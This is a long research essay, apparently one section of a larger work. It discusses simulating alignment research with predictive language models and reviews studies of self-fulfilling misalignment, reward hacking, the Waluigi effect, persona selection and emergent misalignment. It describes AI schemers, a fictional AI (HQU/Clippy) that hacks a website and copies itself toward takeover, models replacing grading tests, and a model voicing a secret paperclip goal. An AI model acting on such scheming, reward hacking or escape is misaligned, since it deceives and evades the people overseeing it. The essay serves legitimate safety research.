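Researchers have recently trained several models on old text, though for other reasons. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text written before 1931. According to an article in the technology news site The Decoder, the model's output treats a second world war as unlikely and describes a 2026 of steamships, railways and penny novels. Its developers also measured how improbable short descriptions of historical events were to the model. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained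 only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that the descriptions become more improbable for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the effect then levels off.

The proposal needs a model that is unlikely to attribute a good essay to an AI, and a model that predicts steamships in 2026 fits that description. But such a model is also bad at predicting a century of invention, and simulating research requires coming up with inventions. The simulated history doesn't have to match the real one, as long as its researchers discover true things. A larger model would presumably do better than talkie, but this weakness is still a reason for caution about expecting a predictor to continue research for decades past its data.

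It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned only from the past. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff date suggests that modern text has leaked into its training data. The test only works for models that can answer questions about events before the cutoff, because a model that gets everything wrong also appears to have no leaks. Even a correct answer about 1850 could come from a modern history book that got into the data by mistake. A current Google model selected the events and marked the answers, so the test also favours events that model has learned about.

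AI can influence these models through the tools that developers use to build them. According to the Hugging Face page *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, talkie's developers used etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides to teach its chat version to follow instructions. They then used reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge, so the judge's preferences affected the chat version's answers. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, the researchers used a language model to help date the books. Such influence does little harm in historical research, but someone who wanted a predictor free of it would have to find and check every step like this.

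The main drawback of an early training cutoff is lost knowledge. Nobody in 1930 was working on AI alignment, so a useful cutoff would have to be much later, after the field had begun but before AI systems wrote much of the available text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting a large set of existing text now, so that developers can still train good models on it years later. But such models would fall further behind the newest science every year. Lucassen sees one advantage in using a model with an older cutoff. A developer in 2035 could take a model trained on text up to 2030 and prompt it with a description of researchers in 2030 choosing an approach that by 2035 had clearly proved right.

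Even a model trained only on old text has one clue about later events in its own existence. If it can infer its size and how developers trained it, it can also infer that someone eventually built a capable AI. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model might make every simulated history lead to its own creation, regardless of the prompt.

### Filtering out what AI systems wrote

Developers could remove only the text written by AI systems instead of discarding all recent text. The predictor would still learn from human writers that AIs exist, but developers would hope it also learned that AI-written text never appears in the data it has to predict. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a few missed passages would contradict this rule. They also expect the problem to grow as AI systems write more of the internet, because any given article will then be more likely to have an AI author.

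Suppose AI systems wrote half of the text in a collection, and a filter removes 99% of it. About 1% of the remaining text is AI-written, and it is probably the AI text that most resembles good human writing. A user who asks for outstanding research may therefore be asking for the kind of text where the AI-written share is highest.

Developers also can't rely on removing only the text that looks harmful. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising Owain Evans's research on models trained on the output of other models, says that removing the visibly bad examples may leave unwanted traits in subtler patterns. To be safe, a filter would have to remove AI-generated text even when it looks harmless.

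Hubinger and colleagues think a malign superintelligence could get around even a perfect filter for AI-written text by persuading people to write what it wanted. A filter therefore helps most against ordinary AI writing, which is by far the most common kind.

### Does the model take the description as real?

All these plans depend on how the predictor interprets the prompt. Lucassen imagines users writing fake press statements, news articles and research papers about a world that suddenly cooperates on alignment. They would end with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020–2030" and let the model continue. If the model treats the documents as genuine, it predicts the overview, but otherwise it may just predict what the user would write next.

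Hubinger and colleagues doubt that faked inputs can reliably fool a strong model, because many things are easier to check than to make. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A user who doesn't know the primes can't make a convincing newspaper from a future in which they have been published, because the model could multiply the printed numbers and find that they are wrong. A video that subtly breaks the laws of physics could also mislead the model, which might conclude that it is an animated film and continue it as one.

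Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor that can recognise an artificial document but still predicts what would follow if the document were real. A historian does something similar when asked what would have happened if a battle had gone the other way. The researchers think it quite plausible that training could produce this behaviour, though they aren't sure. Developers need it anyway, because a model that only predicts longer prompts isn't much use.

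Training can also help the model handle dates better. Developers could label every document with its date and web address, so that a user could ask for a document labelled with a future date. All the labels in the training data would have to be genuine, or the model would learn that some are false. Developers could also train the model on documents in date order, so that it always predicts text written after everything it has seen. But if the data has no long gaps, the model only practises predicting the near future, while a user may want research from decades later.

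*Chronologic* (2026) gives some evidence on how well models can represent another time. It tests them on period text and questions about the past, partly by comparing the probabilities they give to possible answers. Some models trained mostly on recent text do worse than chance on the longer answers, because an answer in modern style can seem more likely to them than the authentic one. Talkie's original version did best in every category of this test. Newer models did much better in another part of the evaluation, and these are some of the results:

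| Model | Fidelity to the date | Error in years | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 | 105.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |

Kimi K3, a large 2026 model, stays closer to the right date than talkie, even though it learned from modern text. A strong model seems able to set aside much of what it has learned when a task requires it. But talkie scores higher for human authenticity. Patient Research also requires something closer to working out how history would have gone if governments had banned AI in 2000, which is harder than sounding like a writer from 1900. A model could get the style right and still let later events influence the story, like the aeroplanes in Jermyn's example.

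### Many short runs

If long simulated futures are dangerous, users could run many short ones. Jermyn proposes asking the predictor for the next five years of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish their work. Users could repeat the request many times, with the simulated researchers working on a different part of the problem each time. They could also ask what those researchers wish they had done instead, and use the answer to choose the next request.

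Running many short simulations works well if many people can work on separate parts of the problem at once. A hundred runs of five years contain 500 years of research, but no researcher in any of them can build on more than five years of new results. If the solution takes thirty steps, and each step depends on the one before, more runs don't help much.

The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of simulating a malign AI, the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Keeping that total risk below 10% would require a risk of only about 0.1% per run. Hubinger and colleagues give the general rule that with a risk p per run, users should expect to simulate one malign AI after about 1/p runs.

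Extra runs add no risk if the model's predictions already settle whether the AI exists and only the users are unsure. The 100 runs are then either all safe or all bad, so the chance of seeing a bad one stays at 1%.

Independent runs are easier to check against one another, though. If one run in a hundred recommends a dangerous design, the other ninety-nine will probably disagree with it. Jermyn therefore suggests comparing textbooks from slightly different simulated histories, and Hubinger and colleagues consider taking a majority vote. Comparison doesn't help if every run is bad in the same way. Voting is also safe only if a malign answer can do no harm before users compare it with the rest, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that such an answer might try to hack the computers it runs on.

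The runs may have more in common than users expect. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes experiments in which language models simulated populations of different individuals, and reports that training models to behave well makes them less varied. If this also applies to simulated researchers, a hundred runs may contain far fewer than a hundred independent ideas, and they may all contain the same mistake.

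Splitting a plan into separate runs can raise or lower the total risk. Lucassen calculated the probabilities for a plan with two independent steps. As before, n is the chance that a simulated world starts without a manipulative AI, and x and y are the chances that the two steps succeed in such a world. Simulating both steps together gives an honest result with probability nxy/(nxy + 1 − n). Simulating them separately gives two honest results with probability nx/(nx + 1 − n) times ny/(ny + 1 − n).

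With n at 99% and two hard steps that each have a 10% chance, separate runs give two honest results 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a joint run. If each step has a 90% chance, the joint run is slightly better, at 98.8% against 97.8%. By these formulas, separate runs are better when x + y is less than 1 − (1 − n)/n, which is close to 1 when AI is unlikely. Each run adds some risk of meeting an AI, so splitting the request only helps when the combined request would look very suspicious.

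Users could try to turn short runs into a longer project by giving the results of each run to the researchers in the next. But if a run produces five years of progress, the next researchers would see it all appear overnight, which would be very strange. The improbabilities multiply with each run, as in the earlier example of results pasted into one prompt after another. If humans have a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing five years of secret work all at once, and a second time is just as unlikely, the chance of both is 1 in a million.

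The history becomes less probable each time because the predictor has to explain every sudden advance, not just the latest. But Hubinger and colleagues note that the predictor will eventually infer, correctly, that the work came from a predictor like itself. This still isn't safe, because the predictor may not expect the other predictor to be aligned. Training a new model on the results has a similar problem, since AI-written text makes the new model more likely to predict AI authors.

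### What can go wrong during a long run

The simulated researchers might realise that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by simulating an interview with Bill Gates. After enough detailed questions about the company, the simulated Gates might guess that someone is using his answers to run it and conclude that he is in a simulation. Nobody knows how he would react. Researchers might reach the same conclusion if their world had avoided AI for centuries through a series of remarkable coincidences.

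A predictor may be able to prevent this by never letting its characters notice anything odd. But people do notice odd things, so the simulation would become less accurate. The loss of accuracy would be especially bad when simulating scientists, because noticing things that don't fit is a large part of their work.

Believing that you live in a simulation isn't dangerous by itself. Many real people think they might, and they still go to work. Jozdien is more worried about a simulated agent that cares about the world outside. It might behave well until it finds evidence, such as the factors of RSA-2048, that people are really using its answers, and only then give bad advice. A user could describe the researcher as very sceptical about living in a simulation, but this adds another condition, which makes the simulated world a little less likely.

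Long runs can also drift towards different characters. Suppose the text so far has a 90% chance of coming from an honest researcher and a 10% chance of coming from a schemer. The honest researcher would use a certain word next 50% of the time, and the schemer would use it 80% of the time. An exact predictor gives the word a probability of 53%. If the word appears, the probability that the author is the schemer rises to 15%, and if it doesn't, it falls to about 4%. On average, it stays at 10% whatever strategy the schemer uses, because an exact predictor has already allowed for that strategy. But if later text makes the author clear, the author will be the schemer in about one run in ten.

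Real models make errors that can upset this balance. If the model chose the word 60% of the time instead of 53%, the schemer's average probability would rise to 10.8%. The next prediction starts from the altered text, so small errors can build up. Always choosing the most likely word can have a much larger effect. After five words with the same probabilities as this one, the schemer's probability would reach 54%.

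In *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough*, Samin argues that such errors could favour dangerous agents. He imagines a character in a room with a microphone. Words spoken near the microphone in all the worlds the model is simulating compete to become the next word of the text, and the model then simulates new worlds that fit the word it picked. A character who understood this would speak loudly and close to the microphone. It might also announce that the next two thousand pages are its inner monologue, which would keep the model's attention on it. Samin thinks that over many steps, characters slightly better at steering the text could become more common until a single powerful agent controls all of it, even if the prompt described only kind and helpful scientists.

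Training wouldn't directly prevent this, because the network learns to predict existing text and never has to continue its own. Samin says he isn't confident in the argument, and that it wouldn't apply in the same way to an ideal predictor. For the argument to work, the model's errors have to keep favouring agents that steer the text. They could just as easily favour dull characters or repetition. In weaker models, Samin expects the text to get steadily worse, which would also ruin a schemer's plans. A model good enough to avoid that decline would presumably make smaller errors, leaving less for a schemer to exploit. The argument therefore works only if the errors are large enough to select for such agents but too small to degrade the text, and nobody has shown that this happens.

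One commenter found the idea plausible but mostly irrelevant, because people will deliberately turn language models into agents long before anyone creates one by accident. That seems right for everyday use, but it is less reassuring for simulated research, where users would deliberately run the model for a very long time. They could limit drift by often restarting the model from human-written text, but to keep their progress they would have to include it in the new prompt, which makes the history less probable.

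### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues' advice to ask for no more than the model can do also applies to simulated researchers. At first, the model can't do anything very dangerous, so almost any request is safe. As it improves, users must choose conditions carefully to keep it simulating humans. This approach reduces the overall danger from AI only if the work that a very capable group of humans could do makes a real difference.

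Developers could make a more modest request and ask for advice on how to use predictors safely. Humans are more likely to make progress on this than to solve alignment completely, so the model is less likely to predict an AI author. But the simulated researchers might conclude that no safe method exists. A careful developer that spent years building the predictor before learning this might have wasted its lead over less careful rivals. Jozdien suggests that even much weaker models could usefully criticise proposals or turn a rough draft into a complete post, and people can check that kind of work fairly easily.

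Competition makes it harder for developers to limit a model to simulating humans. A developer who trains a model directly to do research may get the same work from a smaller model. The cautious developer might then need a larger model, which could be more dangerous in other ways. Careful conditioning also has an advantage only if users understand why a prompt produces good work. If they keep changing the prompt until the answers look better, they are selecting for answers that impress them, and a malign author could write those too.

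## Continuing a story about a superintelligence

The users in those plans try hard to keep a superintelligence out of the text, but others will put one in on purpose, for example by asking for the next chapter of a novel about an AI that escapes from its laboratory. The predictor would then draw on novels, films, forecasts and safety essays that often end badly. A chapter about an escape harms nobody, but the model might act out the AI's part instead of just narrating it.

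### A model that suspects it is the villain

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) imagines how that could happen. A researcher leaves an experimental system called HQU running overnight. HQU learns from rewards on games, programming problems and websites, and also by predicting text. During the night it develops a concept of itself as an agent in the world. It then has to predict an old web page about AIs that behave well at first and later turn on people. The page is a dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy, which wants to make paperclips. The developers had censored politically sensitive terms in the data, but apparently not the word "paperclip".

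To predict Clippy's words, HQU works out what Clippy's situation must be and finds that it matches its own. Assuming that it is Clippy improves its predictions a little, so it gives that idea a probability of about 0.001%. Later, while predicting a review of a game about paperclips, HQU imagines Clippy seizing the world's computers and setting its own reward as high as it likes. The imagined reward is so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy begins to affect HQU's choices, and it starts learning to hack, as Clippy would. It counts those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1%, and its log odds keep rising by one unit an hour, which would take it past 50% in about seven hours if the logarithms are natural. HQU then breaks into a badly written website, copies itself onto the computer behind it, and concludes that it is Clippy, since only Clippy would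 do that.

Much of this depends on reward rather than prediction. If a pure predictor gave the Clippy idea a probability of 0.001%, Clippy's behaviour would account for about 0.001% of its predictions. HQU instead multiplies the probability by the reward. If ordinary success earns one point and taking over the world earns a million, a 0.001% chance of the million is worth ten points on average, so HQU prefers it.

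A pure predictor would also get weaker feedback from its own actions than HQU does. An exact predictor's samples don't raise the average probability of a schemer, so about one run in 100,000 would end with Clippy. HQU picks actions for their reward, and its network keeps learning as it runs, so its suspicion carries over from one task to the next. Most language models don't update their weights during use, but commercial models also trained with rewards are more like HQU than a pure predictor is.

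### Can an author write a plan that works?

Cohen and Hutter include this scenario among their six arguments, though they note that Branwen finds it only plausible enough to discuss. They restate it for a pure imitation learner, without the reward. The learner infers that its recent output is the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then outputs the continuation it predicts, which ends with the AI taking control and humanity dying out.

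They doubt that the learner would, by default, start to believe that every action belongs to a story about a superintelligence. Its data really do come from humans on Earth, and that is a better explanation. The exception is a prompt that deliberately begins such a story. They mention ChaosGPT, a language-model agent whose creator instructed it to destroy humanity.

Even with such a prompt, they argue, the learner would only imitate a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. The author can outline a takeover but can't specify a series of actions that would work. They ask the reader to imagine writing about a superintelligence that conquers the world. Even if someone connected the character's actions to an internet terminal as the author wrote, the character wouldn't conquer anything, and the same goes for a model imitating that author.

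In Branwen's own story, for example, Clippy raises money by finding an arithmetic flaw in the security proofs of a new cryptocurrency, which lets it create coins that nobody can detect. This is enough detail for a reader to follow the plot, but nobody could use it to steal money, because Branwen invented both the currency and the flaw. A perfect imitation of Branwen would produce more passages like this one.

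### A character that knows more than its author

The reply works for a faithful imitator of authors, but a language model also learns from manuals, security reports and huge amounts of code. A thriller writer may have only a vague idea of how to break into a hospital's computers. A model continuing the thriller should be just as vague, because a page of working code would be a poor prediction of what that writer would type. But if the prompt instead begins a log of the villain's commands, a good prediction may be a command that works, because people who write real logs of this kind usually know what they're doing. The character would then have the aims of a fictional villain and the skills of a security expert.

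In the story, HQU has learned from millions of programming examples, so it can tell that a web form uses outdated code and probably doesn't check what visitors type. It gets in with an SQL injection, a common attack that involves entering database commands into a form. Many people could do the same. Developers also make models less faithful to typical authors by training them to give correct and useful answers, even where a novelist would settle for something that sounded right.

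Continuing a story about a superintelligence doesn't make the character superintelligent. The character might have the skills of many human experts at once, but the model would have to guess at anything beyond those skills, as a chess model does when asked to play better than anyone in its data.

Tools also weaken the reply by giving the model feedback. An author describing a takeover has to imagine the result of every step. A model that can run commands gets the real results, including error messages, and can use them to predict a better next command. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with a 70% chance of working. If the character has to get every step right the first time, the plan works about 0.08% of the time. If it can try each step up to three times, and the attempts are independent, the plan works about 58% of the time. Retries help less in real break-ins, because a failed attempt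 may alert someone or can fail repeatedly for the same reason, but the advantage over an author working from imagination is still large.

Cohen and Hutter's reply still gives reason to think human extinction is unlikely, but much less reason to expect protection against theft or sabotage, which some human experts already know how to carry out.

### What models learn from text about AI

Training on text that says AIs betray their makers may change the goals a model gives an AI character, and so how the model behaves when someone asks it to play an AI, even though the text doesn't teach it how to carry out a betrayal. Researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

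*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One model trained on the ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly depictions of other intelligent non-humans, which removed about 9% of the web data. Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and AIs behaving well for the other.

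The researchers then prompted each model to act as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources, with thousands of documents for each question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. Before any further training, the models chose the bad action this often:

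| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to make these models choose worse. But adding millions of documents about bad AIs raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points, and didn't raise it at all on questions the documents didn't cover. A model choosing at random would get 50%, so a result of 51% doesn't show an overall preference for bad choices. Examples of good AIs had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the documents hadn't covered.

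Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the filtered training data contained few AIs facing serious choices, while many of the added documents described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. If so, HQU's developers would have gained more by adding stories about AIs that turned down power than by putting "paperclip" on their list.

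The added text changed the assistant's choices far more than its abilities. After further training, the models with good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and following instructions. By comparison, bad choices fell by 36 points. The experiment didn't test whether any model could carry out the actions it chose, and models of this size can't do long tasks with tools. The results therefore concern a character's apparent values and provide little evidence about how dangerous a capable character would be.

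Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Developers could get much of this benefit without starting again. The researchers took a model near the end of its original training and gave it one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about good AIs. After safety training, it chose the bad action about 15% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that had received such documents throughout.

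According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, the effects of safety training also weaken if developers later fine-tune the models on harmless material, and the models drift back towards their earlier rates of bad choices. Those given extra negative text get worse, while those given only positive text get better. This suggests that safety training partly hides what a model learned earlier instead of removing it. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, and two-option questions are a crude test of character.

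### Descriptions without demonstrations

An earlier experiment at Anthropic used larger models and looked at behaviour in longer tasks. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write two sets of fictional documents. One set claimed that Claude always hacks its rewards when it can, and the other that it never does. Neither set contained examples of hacking.

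The researchers trained existing models on 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million tokens of the second. They then gave the models tempting requests, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, where exaggerating its features or playing down its faults counted as a hack. In XL, the largest model they tested, hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% with the second. In Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% with the second. The researchers couldn't explain why the first set didn't increase hacking in another model, L. The second set didn't reduce hacking in the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task.

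This is the closest experimental result to Branwen's idea. The models were trained on text about how an AI behaves, with no demonstrations to copy, and they moved towards that behaviour. Much of what they did was mild, though, and some of the criteria were so loose that a well-meaning answer could count as a hack. A more serious test gave Haiku coding problems and the code that would grade its answers, which had a weakness it could exploit. After training on the documents about a cheating Claude and some simple training in answer format, Haiku tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Without those documents, it tried in 0.02% of cases.

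Realistic safety training eliminated or nearly eliminated these attempts. Some smaller effects remained, such as slightly more hacking on the ordinary tasks. In a further experiment, models showed very little reasoning about rewards after training that made them helpful. When the researchers then rewarded hacking, all the models hacked more, but those trained on the documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often. As with the drift that Tice and colleagues found, the earlier text seemed to affect how the models responded to later training.

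Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they don't indicate an immediate danger. They concentrated a very large amount of text about one trait at the end of training, whereas an ordinary training set would scatter the same claims among other text. The extra training also made the models somewhat worse at writing correct code, so the documents about cheating did not make them more capable.

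Some evidence suggests that early text matters less. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments in an artificial world where the researchers controlled all of a small model's training data. They varied the share of misaligned data in its first stage of training, trained it to behave well, and then trained it to misbehave on a narrow set of tasks. The early share made little difference to how widely the misbehaviour spread when the tasks were easy, but for harder tasks the model did depend on having met the misaligned version early on. The researchers say that a similar test in natural language would take too much computation. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples didn't protect models against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training in bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

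These experiments asked models to play an ordinary assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's worry that the problem could become much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because their learned associations with such AIs seem far more negative. A model might have learned to expect assistants to be helpful and superintelligences to be murderous, and behave differently depending on which it takes itself to be. OpenAI raises a related concern in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* about agents whose expectations come partly from stories of humans losing control to malicious AIs.

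### Does a good character turn into its opposite?

If good examples help, developers could describe a very good AI and have the model play it. The Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi, is an objection to this. According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which credits the idea to Nardo (2023), the effect is that training a model to have a desirable property can make the opposite property easier to bring out.

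Nardo gave several reasons to expect this. Rules tend to appear near accounts of people breaking them. If an online forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, its members have probably been discussing pink elephants. Stories also pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits, and a character who insists early on that he is loyal may well turn out to be a traitor. It is also easier to describe a character's opposite than to describe a new character from scratch. A full description of an honest, careful and kind doctor might take a page, but a reader who has it needs only one more sentence to picture her evil twin. Training that picks out the doctor therefore also provides most of the information needed to pick out the twin.

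Nardo also made the stronger conjecture that conversations tend to end with the predictor simulating a villain. Good behaviour never rules out a villain, because a villain can pretend to be good for as long as he likes. But a single truly villainous act rules out a good character, who would never commit one. It therefore seems that any long enough conversation will end with a villain.

With an exact predictor, a long conversation doesn't make bad behavior inevitable. Suppose a good character always writes polite lines, a villain's lines are equally likely to be polite or rude, and the predictor starts by giving each character a 50% chance. Each polite line halves the odds of the villain, so after ten his probability is 1 in 1,025. However long the conversation continues, the chance that a rude line appears never exceeds 50%, the villain's starting probability.

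The conjecture is more plausible if the model can only use recent text. If it uses just the last ten lines, the villain's probability can't fall below 1 in 1,025, so each new line has at least about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude. Over 10,000 lines, the chance of at least one rude line is about 99%, and if the villain then stays rude, the hero never returns. But this depends on a very short memory, since with 100 lines the villain's probability can fall below 1 in 10³⁰. Nardo accepted that the change isn't inevitable and that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

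The early evidence was mostly anecdotal. In published conversations from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became hostile and stayed that way. But users who got ChatGPT to give a forbidden answer by having it play a rebellious character reported that it often went back to normal at the next request. Fiction also has plenty of changes from bad to good, such as the miser who becomes generous or the rude detective who turns out to be kind.

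*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* questions whether training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit when the trait is simple and already common in the data. A model that has learned from millions of polite and rude letters can already produce a rude one from a very short prompt, so further training in politeness adds little to that ability. The argument for an effect is stronger when the character is unusual and would otherwise be hard to specify.

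Later experiments mostly suggest that good characters don't easily turn bad. The documents that Tice and colleagues added often described the bad option in detail before the AI rejected it, which should have given the model a clear picture of the bad character. The model still chose that option much less often. Training can also reverse a bad character. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), fine-tuning made models much more harmful, and further training realigned them.

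Two results look a little like the effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the documents about an honest Claude reduced hacking in the XL model but raised its reasoning about rewards from 0.5% to 2.2%. The researchers' simpler explanation is that some of those documents said honesty was the best way to earn rewards. In the second result, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on extra stories of bad AIs chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model after both had safety training. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A clear picture of one character may thus help a model learn its opposite, but here the change was from bad to good.

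None of these experiments directly tests Nardo's main claim, which is about how easily someone can deliberately bring out the opposite character. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much prompting models with and without added good examples need before they play that character. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so others could try this.

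## The AI assistant as a simulated character

Most people who use a language model type a question, and an assistant with a name like Claude or ChatGPT answers. The network still writes the answer by predicting text, but the character whose words it predicts is not based on a real person. A model can learn to write as a doctor from the writing of many real doctors, but when developers first wanted a model to write as a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed for it to learn from.

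In 2021, researchers put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant ahead of the user's question (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). This prompt conditioned the model to continue the pattern and answer as the assistant. Companies now add post-training, in which they fine-tune the model on such conversations and use reinforcement learning to reward the answers they prefer. Because reinforcement learning rewards those answers however the model produces them, the assistant can end up with abilities that nobody demonstrated to it.

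### A part with most of the lines missing

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers had left this character badly underspecified. Telling an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless determines how it should answer a question about cooking, but not what it wants or how it would react if engineers rewrote it. The model still has to predict what the character would do, so it fills the gaps with whatever else it has learned about AIs, including stories and essays in which they turn on people.

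A commenter on *the void* advises developers not to have the assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor. The commenter argues that the language model is the simulator and the assistant is the simulacrum, so describing the assistant as a predictor is at best confusing. The description is also circular, because a character defined as whatever the model predicts gives the model nothing to base its predictions on. And it encourages the character to see itself as empty, with no real preferences. The commenter would rather have developers write a character who deserves trust, then treat that character with respect and a reasonable amount of trust.

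Hubinger agreed with nearly all of nostalgebraist's essay, except the claim that discussing possible alignment problems substantially affects models. Experiments by Tice and colleagues partly support both writers. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data improved a model's choices, but adding text about bad AIs made those choices only slightly worse.

Another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that many different characters would behave well throughout training, and that some of them would be deceptive. On this view, text about misaligned AIs mainly affects which of these characters the model ends up with. If so, developers might not know which character the model has, even if it behaves perfectly in training.

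### What sort of character would say that?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call a similar idea the persona selection model and try to get predictions from it. They propose that a language model first learns to simulate many personas, from real people to robots in films, and that post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. To predict how the product will behave, they say we should study the Assistant's character, much as we would a person's.

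Marks and colleagues also use the idea to predict the effects of training. Training a model on an example of the Assistant answering a request should make the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give that answer. They compare this to raising children. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

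In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training included no German answers, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. It had learned a fact about a character from the statements and used it when playing that character.

Assistants also sometimes talk as though they had human bodies. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Both examples fit the idea that the assistant is a character built from human ones, but "our ancestors" is weak evidence because most writers would begin that sentence the same way.

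Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. More likely, the model was writing an AI character with a secret goal and filled in the most common one from stories about AI.

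Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside networks. Lu and others found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it is behaving like an AI assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people, so post-training apparently picked out an existing region of activation space. When researchers push the activations in the opposite direction, the model seems to lose its assistant identity.

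### Narrow training and broad malice

The best-known evidence for persona selection comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. The models then began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-weight model. The effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as teaching material.

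The last result makes sense if the model is estimating who would write such code, but it is hard to explain if the insecure code itself made the model malicious. Someone who adds vulnerabilities to a stranger's program without mentioning them is probably incompetent or hostile, while a teacher who shows a class an example of one is neither. Developers can use this to keep the model from becoming broadly malicious by adding a request for insecure code to the training examples, a method called inoculation prompting.

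*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car repairs and several other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect doesn't require a large model. The paper cites experiments by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

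Reinforcement learning also produced it when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example of bad behaviour, so the researchers suggest that the model must already contain something like a general bad character that is easy to bring out. The model sometimes named such a character in its written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona".

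To look for this character, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, each linked to some kind of content. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the others related to sarcasm.

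Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). By adding a single feature at a time, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

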